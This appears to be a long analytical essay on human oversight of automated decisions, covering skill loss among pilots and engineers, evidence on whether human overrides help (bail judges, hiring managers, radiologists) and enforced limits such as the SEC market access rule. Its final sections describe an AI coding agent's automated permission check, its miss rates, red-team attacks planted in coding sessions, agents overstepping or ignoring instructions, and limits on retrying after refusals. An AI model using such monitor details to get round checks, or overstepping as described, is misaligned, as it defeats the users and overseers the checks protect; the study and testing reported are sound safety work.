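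One engineer worried less about being unable to program alone than about being unable to supervise the AI safely. A security engineer said the AI had proposed something clever in a dangerous way, as a talented junior might, and that only an experienced person would have recognised the problem. Others thought they were learning faster because they could test more ideas.

The replies were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to volunteer. People are also poor judges of their own decline. In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence, and Haslbeck and colleagues note that the pilots had rated their skills above that level. An engineer's confidence that they have lost no important skills is therefore weak evidence.

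### Which skills oversight needs

Some of Anthropic's engineers accepted that their programming skills were fading. One said, "I just don't need them anymore!" and added that the skills could come back if necessary. This view has some historical support. Most programmers stopped managing computer memory by hand when programming languages began to do it for them, and few people now consider that a crisis.

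A loss of skill matters if a supervisor needs that skill to notice the machine's error, find its cause or decide what to do. Fifteen of the 16 pilots in Casner's experiment could still operate the old radio equipment, a skill they could probably do without. But the pilots made mistakes in keeping track of where they were and what came next. They had lost this skill or never had it, and someone supervising a navigation computer needs it too.

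Shen and Tamkin drew a similar distinction in their quiz between writing code and understanding it. They left out questions on writing code, partly because anyone can look up the correct punctuation, and tested whether people could read code, find errors and understand the concepts. The group that had used AI did worse on these skills, which they would need to supervise an AI programmer.

An organisation can more easily give up the skill of doing the whole job by hand if the work can wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, which isn't possible for an aircraft in flight. The insurer could hold injury claims for two days while engineers repaired its software. It would still need some people who could tell that the software had gone wrong, but not 104 people who could together decide 10,000 claims a day.

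### Where rule writers get their knowledge

Oversight by design also depends on knowledge of cases. Research on skill loss has concentrated on operators, so applying it to rule writers is an inference, but Bainbridge's account gives good reason for it. If people understand a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, a rule writer who has never handled a claim will understand claims poorly. Bainbridge also observed that written procedures can't cover every possibility and that organisations expect operators to fill the gaps, which means the operators are the people who know where the gaps are.

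Suppose the insurer flags every repair bill above €5,000. An experienced handler might know that some garages split a large bill in two, and would write the rule to add up all bills for the same car. A newcomer could discover this from the records, but only if they thought to look.

Automation shrinks the supply of experienced claims handlers. Suppose the insurer once employed 104 people to decide claims and now employs six to review flagged ones, and that 15% leave each year. At that rate, about one recruit in five will stay for ten years. With 104 posts, the insurer hires about three people a year who will stay that long. With six posts, it hires one every five or six years, and that person will spend the decade reviewing only flagged claims.

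Fan cites research suggesting that automating entry-level tasks removes the work through which juniors pick up unwritten knowledge, and other studies that found firms adopting AI hired fewer juniors. However, hiring figures don't measure expertise, and the remaining juniors may learn faster. A senior engineer at Anthropic regretted that juniors asked for help less often, but thought they got better answers from the AI and learned faster.

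### Keeping skills in use

Bainbridge's simplest remedy for skill loss was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators would have welcomed this. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

Aviation has adopted regular manual practice more formally than most industries. American regulators tell pilots to maintain their manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, and the airlines' international association recommends regular manual flying. The studies of long-haul pilots support this advice, but they compared pilots who already flew different amounts. A trial that gave some pilots extra practice and tested them later would provide stronger evidence.

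Practice has to exercise the skill at risk. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director on, so they moved the controls while the machine calculated where to go. Casner and colleagues doubted this was enough even to keep pilots good at reading their instruments. Employers can also discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists restrictive company policies and pilots' fear of being flagged by flight-data monitoring among the obstacles to practice. An insurer that ranks its reviewers by speed would give them a similar reason to avoid working by hand.

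Bainbridge recommended simulators where manual work is too risky or disruptive. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general ways of diagnosing problems as well as responses to known faults. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the three failures than those who didn't, possibly because the training repeated a few familiar faults.

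Simulator sessions may not replace everyday practice. All the pilots in Haslbeck's study had four simulator events a year, and the long-haul captains still flew less accurately. But the captains' recent sessions had focused more on command decisions, while the first officers' had included manual flying.

The insurer could have each of its six reviewers decide ten ordinary claims a day without seeing the software's answer. At five minutes a claim, this would take a total of five hours a day, about a ninth of the time they spend on flagged claims. They could then compare their decisions with the software's and investigate any differences, which would give them the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential.

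Working some cases unaided may not be enough to preserve skill. In the Polish endoscopy study, 19 doctors performed an average of 34 unaided examinations each in the three months after AI was introduced, and their detection rate still fell. However, a doctor who misses a polyp usually gets no immediate sign of it, so the insurer's reviewers might benefit more from unaided work if they learned of their mistakes the same day.

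Recruits need help that leaves the thinking to them. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary-school pupils, in which an ordinary AI tutor improved marks on practice problems by 48% but lowered marks on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice marks by 127%, with no detectable harm or clear benefit in the exam. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* reports a two-year trial in which a tutor that coached pupils without giving answers taught them no more than ordinary practice software did. An insurer could reasonably choose software that coaches its recruits over software that answers for them, but it would still have to give the recruits claims to decide.

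## Whether human review improves decisions in practice

Even a reviewer who has kept every skill can make decisions worse by overriding the machine when it was right. Researchers have measured the balance of helpful and harmful overrides among judges, hiring managers, bank staff and radiologists. Some improve greatly on the machine's decisions, and others would do better to accept them.

### Three results to compare

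To tell whether review helps, an organisation needs to compare the decisions people make alone, those the machine makes alone, and those they make together on the same cases. Many studies compare only people with and without the machine, so review can appear to help even when the machine alone would have done better.

Suppose people working without software would get 2% of the insurer's 10,000 claims wrong. In the flagging calculation, reviewers corrected 24 of the software's 50 errors and created ten new ones. Less careful reviewers might correct the same 24 but create 40 new errors by overturning 8% of the correct decisions they saw.

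| Who decides | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|
| People alone | 200 |
| Software alone | 50 |
| Software with careful reviewers | 36 |
| Software with less careful reviewers | 66 |

The less careful group of reviewers does worse than the software alone, although both groups look like an improvement on 200 errors. If a decision has only two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, review helps when more than half of the overrides are right. The careful reviewers are right in 24 of 34 overrides (71%), and the less careful ones in 24 of 64 (38%).

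*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

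The average conceals two opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. One of the experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, shows the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
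| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust AI. This fits the results of a bird-classification task, in which people and AI together scored nine percentage points higher than the better of the two alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no detectable difference on average.

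AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023. If the pattern holds, human overrides would now help on fewer tasks. But the experiments measured only performance on the task, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about oversight by exception. Only three experiments divided the work between person and machine in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to rely on.

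### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the evidence needed to judge them. If the insurer refuses a claim as fraudulent, it may never learn that the customer was honest. American bail decisions are hard to evaluate for the same reason, because nobody can observe whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released.

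Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in about 12% of the cases where it recommended release and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

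A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply be more lenient, which isn't a mistake in predicting risk. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83 of every 100 defendants, the study compared those 83 with the 83 who had the lowest risk scores. If the judge's group missed court or were arrested again more often, the judge was worse than the algorithm at choosing whom to release.

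The algorithm's 83 would include some people the judge had detained, whose behaviour on release is unknown. To estimate it, the researchers used the court's rota, which gave judges on the same shifts a nearly random mix of defendants. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score and others released fewer. The researchers tracked how misconduct changed with the share released, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release them all. They repeated this for a range of scores. Assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant would have shown only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

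An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Overrides raised defendant misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The best 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

The six or so better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They had similar years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offence,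 the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores, but their predictions did not detectably improve.

The judges' working conditions also made it hard to notice what a machine had missed. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. A judge who questioned defendants at length might do better. The estimate extends a trend beyond the data, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

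### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied hiring at 15 firms that recruited for routine service jobs such as data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating.

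Turnover was expensive for these firms because new recruits spent weeks in paid training and half left within about three months. Introducing the test led the firms to hire people who stayed longer. But managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers at the same location who chose from similar applicants. A firm whose managers rarely made exceptions could expect its recruits to stay about 15% longer than one whose managers often did.

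A manager might have made an exception for a good reason that the averages don't show, such as an unusually weak group of green applicants. The researchers could test this when a manager passed over an applicant but hired them in a later month. Green applicants hired late stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired before them. They stayed 4% longer than yellow applicants, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also found no sign that managers were accepting shorter service in return for faster work.

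The evidence is less direct than in the bail study because it compares managers with one another, not with the test deciding alone. The firms' records also omitted job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined offers would wrongly appear to have made an exception. The result held when the researchers included only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error was less likely. Hoffman and colleagues warn against applying the result to more skilled work, where a manager may learn more from an interview.

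### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems partly to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight has this effect in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals from Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a loan or a job (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

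Some professionals worked alone, while others saw grades from one of two AIs. The "generic" AI took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they were using, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed both systems to the same extent. Those working alone had slightly favoured women, those with the generic AI favoured men, and those with the fair AI favoured neither. Removing gender from the software's inputs therefore prevented the gender bias that human review had failed to correct. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias, perhaps because German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals preferred Italians.

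Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system's advice, and on average the AI's help did not raise their earnings. They followed the advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy, but often enough for its bias to affect their choices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

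People may also accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call *selective adherence*. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. They thought a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare-benefit investigations might have made officials more careful.

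The Joint Research Centre's results don't clearly show selective adherence either. In Gaudeul and colleagues' analysis, personal preferences influenced people working alone as much as people using either AI, although they conclude that participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. A related effect did appear in Kentucky's courts, where judges received recommendations based on defendants' risk scores. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed them more than others.

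A more recent experiment at the University of Washington suggests that people can pick up a bias from a machine even if they did not hold it before. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants' choices followed the bias in a simulated AI's suggestions. The laboratory setting let the researchers control exactly how biased the advice was, but participants had no company or colleagues to answer to.

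### Radiologists who were usually right

Radiology provides the clearest evidence that overrides can help. Iversen's *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (2026) describes a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in which researchers at the American hospital group Northwell Health examined 32,501 chest scans for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists who could see an AI tool's result agreed with it in 97.8% of cases.

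Where they disagreed, specialists in chest imaging decided who was right. The trade magazine RT reports that the radiologists were right in 88.7% of these cases and the AI in 11.3%. The published percentages make it possible to work out roughly how many scans were involved:

| Disagreement | Scans | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| AI saw no clot, radiologist did | About 540 | 89.8% |
| AI saw a clot, radiologist did not | About 175 | 85.6% |

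If the AI had decided alone, about 630 of these 715 scans would have had the wrong result, instead of about 80. Most importantly, the radiologists found clots that the AI had missed in 483 patients, 15% of all patients found to have clots. The radiologists had a far better record than the bail judges, though they overrode the AI much less often.

The specialists examined only disagreements, so they could not find clots that both the radiologist and the AI missed. The study can show that radiologists improved on the AI's readings, but it had no group of radiologists working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI helped them. The radiologists' advantage over the AI may also be smaller than the final paper reports. When the researchers presented the study at a conference in 2024, they said the AI had been right in 23% of disagreements, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms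 need for strong AI oversight*. On either figure, the radiologists' overrides corrected many more errors than they introduced.

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 produced very different results. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a specialist backed the original radiologist's report almost every time. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested seven radiologists on X-rays of children with brittle bones and counted the cases in which at least five of them disagreed with the AI. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists could use or ignore an AI tool for detecting broken bones. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* compared readers with different levels of experience in Singapore.

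| What radiologists were looking for | Disagreements in which they were right |
|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 544 of 546 (over 99%) |
| Fractures in children with brittle bones | 76 of 86 (88%) |
| Fractures after an injury | 68 of 144 (47%) |
| Breast cancer: consultants | 145 of 319 (45%) |
| Breast cancer: senior residents | 142 of 380 (37%) |
| Breast cancer: junior residents | 278 of 838 (33%) |

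In the injury study, the AI alone interpreted 94.1% of cases correctly and radiologists using it 93.4%. The radiologists raised fewer false alarms but missed more fractures, so review exchanged one kind of error for another more than it improved decisions. When counted by patient instead of by fracture, both were right 96.5% of the time. By contrast, *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* found that AI alone was right in 90.1% of cases of suspected bleeding in the brain, and radiologists with access to it in 99.5%. The AI tools raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists four.

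Specialists who settle these disagreements may share the first radiologist's training and habits, and may favour a colleague's opinion. That could make the radiologists look more accurate than they are, especially in the lung nodule study, where one specialist reviewed every discrepancy. A later biopsy or follow-up scan would be a more independent test, but most patients don't have one.

Some overrides of correct advice come from distrust. In a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women, AI served as a third reader of mammograms alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that clinicians recalled 4.6% of women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone, although the AI found cancer at a higher rate. At another hospital, AuntMinnieEurope reports, radiographers overrode an AI in 204 of 1,052 X-ray examinations. The AI made 101 errors, so at least half of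 the overrides changed findings that the researchers counted as correct. Some of these changes may have been harmless, since the AI could mark a finding as "doubtful" and leave the radiographer to settle it.

Rates of disagreement also change as people get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for lung clots at another American hospital system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, but 12% by the second. They might have learned that the AI was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Death rates stayed about the same while the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. That is reassuring, but death rates are too blunt a measure to show which explanation is right.

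After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. The two groups can't both be using the tool well unless their patients are very different, so a hospital's average override rate is a poor guide to whether any one radiologist's overrides help.

### What separates helpful overrides from harmful ones

Whether overrides improve decisions depends a good deal on the reviewer's skill relative to the software's. In Singapore, more experienced readers were right more often in disagreements, as the experiments on hotel reviews and birds would suggest. An insurer should therefore expect a reviewer's overrides to become less useful as its software improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Better software may also make the reviewer less diligent. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people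 have less reason to make an effort when an AI is more accurate, so they can make worse decisions with a better algorithm.

Someone less accurate than the machine can still contribute if they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test of this using more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written medical cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors tended to cancel out. But the researchers pooled the diagnoses, whereas an override lets one person decide. The insurer could apply the finding by requiring a second reviewer to agree before anyone overturned a decision the software had made with high confidence.

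Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes from the machine when they have information it lacks. At an American child-abuse hotline, a software fault made a risk tool show wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation for those families, though nobody had told them about the fault. They could use the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score. Extra information does not always improve decisions, since most of the bail judges also had facts that the algorithm did not use, and used them badly. The insurer's reviewers would probably learn more from telephoning a repair garage than from rereading the file the software had already processed.

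People also need to find out whether their overrides were right. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the workers they had chosen, so they had little chance to notice that those hired as exceptions left early. Bail judges see the failures of people they release but cannot see which of the people they detained would have behaved well. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained that they had no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. Radiologists can sometimes compare their reading with a later scan, but even this can mislead. When radiologists at the hospitals in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not detect, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot. The first diagnosis might have been wrong, or treatment might have cleared the clot.

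Human review can't improve decisions if reviewers have no time to examine the cases. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were signing off refusals in batches, after a computer system had matched each patient's diagnosis against a list of tests and procedures the company would pay for. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken at the five minutes per claim assumed for the hypothetical insurer.

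Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and that nobody is denied care because the review takes place after treatment. A refusal can still leave the patient with the bill. The reported figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, and matching codes against a list may require little judgement. But a doctor can't examine a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. If that figure is right, the doctor's signature would change almost none of the computer's decisions and would mainly make the process look like case-by-case approval.

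Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on overrides suits every decision-maker, since the best judges' overrides improve decisions and most judges' do not. The insurer could find out which of its reviewers resemble the best judges. Its six reviewers together make about 34 overrides a day, or some 110 each in a month of 20 working days. If an experienced colleague judged those cases without knowing which answer came from the software, a month would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who is right 71% of the time from one who is right half the time. The insurer could then let the more accurate reviewer overturn decisions independently and ask the other to send proposed changes to someone else.

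## How people set limits that bind an automated system

Even the insurer's best reviewers cannot catch errors in the roughly 9,460 claims a day that never reach them. Protection against those errors must be in place before the software decides the claims, and oversight by design provides it by setting limits on the software.

### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

The engineer Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while its controls keep its behaviour within constraints, such as a rule that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint. An older view is that accidents start with a broken part or a careless operator, and that engineers prevent them by making parts and people more reliable.

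Leveson points to accidents in which no component failed. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software each worked as specified, but nobody had made sure that the software would ignore such jolts before touchdown.

Leveson finds the constraints a system needs by starting from the losses people want to avoid and asking how each action could cause one. An action can be unsafe because the system takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. The insurer's software for injury claims could pay someone who isn't hurt, refuse someone who is, pay before a court has settled who was at fault, or end monthly payments while the customer still can't work. An insurer worried about its own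 money might think only of the first. The method depends on people to imagine the losses, and it doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

### From a harm to a limit

Setting a limit takes six steps. First, the insurer has to name the harm precisely enough to plan for it. "Fraud" is too broad, but "a criminal poses as a repair garage and collects a large sum before anyone notices" is specific enough.

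The organisation then states a limit in terms that a machine can measure. Software can add up payments but can't measure whether a garage is honest, so the limit might be that no bank account receives more than €20,000 in 24 hours without a person's approval. This only approximates the harm. A criminal could still take €19,000, and an honest garage that repairs a dozen hail-damaged cars may reach the limit.

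The third step is to decide where to enforce the cap. If the claims software keeps the running total, a fault that makes it pay the wrong garage could also corrupt the total. A separate payment system, which the claims software has no authority to change, would still apply the cap. It would also count payments that staff or other programs order.

The insurer can then test the cap by applying it to last year's payments to see how many honest garages it would have delayed. If the cap would have held 12 payments a day, reviewing them at five minutes each would take an hour. The insurer should also try to get past the cap, for example by ordering two payments of €12,000, one just before midnight and one just after. If both go through, the payment system is counting calendar days instead of 24-hour periods.

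The cap also needs a named owner who decides requests to raise it and is accountable for the result. Otherwise, the claims, fraud and software departments might each assume that another is responsible for it.

Finally, the insurer sets a date for revising the cap and lists events that should bring the date forward, such as a new type of policy or a month in which the cap blocks nothing. A cap fixed in euros gets stricter as repair prices rise. If the cap never blocks a payment, there may have been no fraud, but the cap could also be broken or far too high, so somebody should test it again.

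### Five kinds of limit

A cap on payments is one of five common kinds of limit:

| Kind of limit | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Fixed cap | No bank account receives more than €20,000 in 24 hours |
| Restricted scope | The software can open motor claims but not medical records |
| Forbidden action | The software can't change a customer's bank details |
| Compulsory stop | All automatic payments stop if an hour's total reaches three times the usual amount |
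| Safe default | If the fraud check doesn't respond, the payment waits |

A fixed cap lets the insurer calculate its largest possible loss. If staff discover a false garage within three days, the €20,000 daily cap limits the loss to about €60,000 per bank account. A criminal with ten accounts could take ten times as much, so the insurer might also cap total payments to all new garages.

A list of forbidden actions lets an automated system do anything the list's writers forgot to include. Restricting the system's scope is safer because it blocks anything they did not think to allow, but it also interrupts more legitimate work.

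A compulsory stop suits work that can wait. Bainbridge recommended it for industrial plants that are cheap to shut down. Holding an insurance payment is safe when the claim is for a windscreen, but could be dangerous when a hospital is waiting for approval to operate on a patient.

The insurer could write all five as instructions to an AI agent instead, but the agent might misread or disregard them. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose recording an application's permitted behaviour in a "behavioral envelope" that separate software enforces. One component checks the agents' dealings with tools, data and one another. Another controls whether agents may change the application, for example by adding a new agent. Their prototype of selected parts shows that the mechanism can run, but not how much harm it would prevent.

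Instructions are still necessary where a machine can't measure what matters. An insurer may want its automated agent to be considerate towards a bereaved customer, for example, and no payment system can enforce that.

### The US market access rule

US law requires stockbrokers to set limits of this kind. By 2010, some were letting customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identity, without any check by the broker. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* cites an estimate that such "naked" access accounted for 38% of daily US stock market volume. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them.

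The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could send 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes. Two minutes would be fast for a person to spot the fault, so oversight by exception is too slow here.

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Its text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers all six steps:

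| Step | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Name the harm | Brokers must control the financial, regulatory and other risks of access to the market |
| State the limit | They set a credit threshold for each customer, a capital threshold for their own trading, and limits on the price and size of orders |
| Decide where to enforce it | Their controls reject an order that breaks a limit before it enters the market |
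| Test it | They review the controls at least once a year and document the review |
| Assign an owner | They keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, and the chief executive certifies the system every year |
| Set when to revise it | They must deal promptly with any problems they find |

The rule also requires brokers to block duplicate orders and orders for securities that a customer isn't allowed to trade. A broker may hand some of the regulatory checks to another broker by written contract, but remains responsible for them.

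The timing of a check matters. Some firms asked whether they could let a forbidden order reach the exchange and then cancel it immediately. SEC staff answered in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that they could not, because somebody might accept the order before it was cancelled. The insurer would face the same problem if it sent payments first and tried to recall the bad ones.

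A limit's effect also depends on what the check counts. The SEC requires brokers to measure exposure by the orders they send, including unfilled ones, because a program can send thousands before the first trade. Some traders expect only a small share of their orders to be filled, so a broker may discount unfilled orders if it has a reasonable model of how many will be filled and keeps checking the model's accuracy.

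Dividing a limit between several places can make it stricter than intended. If a customer has a credit limit of $1 million and trades on five exchanges, a broker with separate controls at each may set five limits of $200,000. The broker can't raise the limit on one exchange when the customer has used less on the others, so the customer can't place $300,000 of orders on a single exchange.

The rule lets brokers choose their own thresholds, but they must be ready to show why they chose each one and how it limits their exposure. They may also raise a threshold after it has blocked an order, if they follow their procedures and record the reason. This flexibility is sensible, since a limit that suits a pension fund would be useless for a small investor. But it also means that a broker can formally comply with a threshold too high to block anything. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry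 Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, lists unreasonable thresholds among the faults it has found.

FINRA also describes good practice at some firms, which use "hard" blocks that stop an order outright and "soft" blocks that hold it until a member of staff releases it and records why. A supervisor then checks the reasons. Soft blocks work like the insurer's flags, except that the order always waits for a person. Firms also test whether their hard blocks trigger, and make sure that a temporarily raised limit returns to its old value.

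The rule shows that an industry can make limits compulsory even when its systems trade at very high speed. It does not show how many losses the limits have prevented, because the losses that rejected orders would have caused are hard to count. The rule was in force in 2012, but faulty software at the broker Knight Capital still flooded the market with unintended orders.

### Permissions for a coding agent

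An order to buy shares has a price and a size, so a broker can check it against numerical limits. Many of a coding agent's actions can't be checked this way. Deleting a file may be routine or disastrous, depending on what the file contains and whether the user wanted it deleted. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore combines fixed rules with a second AI model, the automated check that outperformed people in the planted-command trial.

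In the system Anthropic describes, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do commands on the user's list of allowed commands, although the system ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command. The agent may also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. Everything else goes to the automated check.

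By default, the check treats only the user's current project as trusted, and other destinations as places where data might leak. More than twenty rules block actions such as permanently destroying data, switching off logs, or releasing changes to the public without review. A few exceptions permit harmless actions that the rules would otherwise block. To be safe, the check also treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it.

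Normally a user's clear request can authorise a risky action. Anthropic has since added rules that block certain actions even if the user asks for them. One forbids sending code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add their own. A user who wants a blocked action has to leave this mode or run the command themselves.

When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, the agent shuts down instead. This compulsory stop limits how often an agent can try to get round a refusal.

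Ordinary software applies fixed rules, so no argument can change the result. The agent can't overrule the automated check either, but the check relies on a model that can be wrong. It prevents an action only if the model detects the danger, and even a rule that always denies works only if the model identifies the action as one the rule covers.

The check's error rates depend on how Anthropic tunes it. A fast first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. In the company's early tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed about 7% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped. As mentioned earlier, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the real cases, so Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

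Anthropic later tested the check with Apollo Research, a safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve the check, and kept others back for a second test. On the attacks kept back, the improved check caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The insurer should hold back cases in the same way, because people can easily write a rule that handles every example they have seen but few others.

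### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared the automated check with manual approval in real use. In May and June 2026, it used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting records from a company's live database.

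Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic examined.

This agrees with the result of the planted-command trial and has the advantage of covering real work. But Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two arrangements. The automated check was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and they may have been more experienced or had less dangerous work. The real difference could also be larger than the figures suggest if they chose the automated check for their longest and riskiest tasks.

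Using only flagged sessions can also make one arrangement look safer when it isn't. Suppose each arrangement had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flagged 380 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the others, including all 24 harmful sessions each time, the rates of harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders can't rule this out.

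The grades also came from a model, and Anthropic sells the product. A stronger test would randomly assign users to an arrangement and count the harm in all their sessions, flagged or not. Until someone runs that test, the comparison is reasonable evidence that the automated check is no worse than ordinary users clicking "approve", but weak evidence that it cuts serious harm by more than half.

### Steering agents before they start

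Programmers also set their own restrictions on agents before handing over a task. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are today.

Some of the developers put a lot of work into preparation. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions for each project and called it the most important asset. Others used the default settings, and one couldn't change them because a different team had installed the agent. The developers knew instructions were unreliable. One said the agent sometimes followed them and sometimes went "on a tangent".

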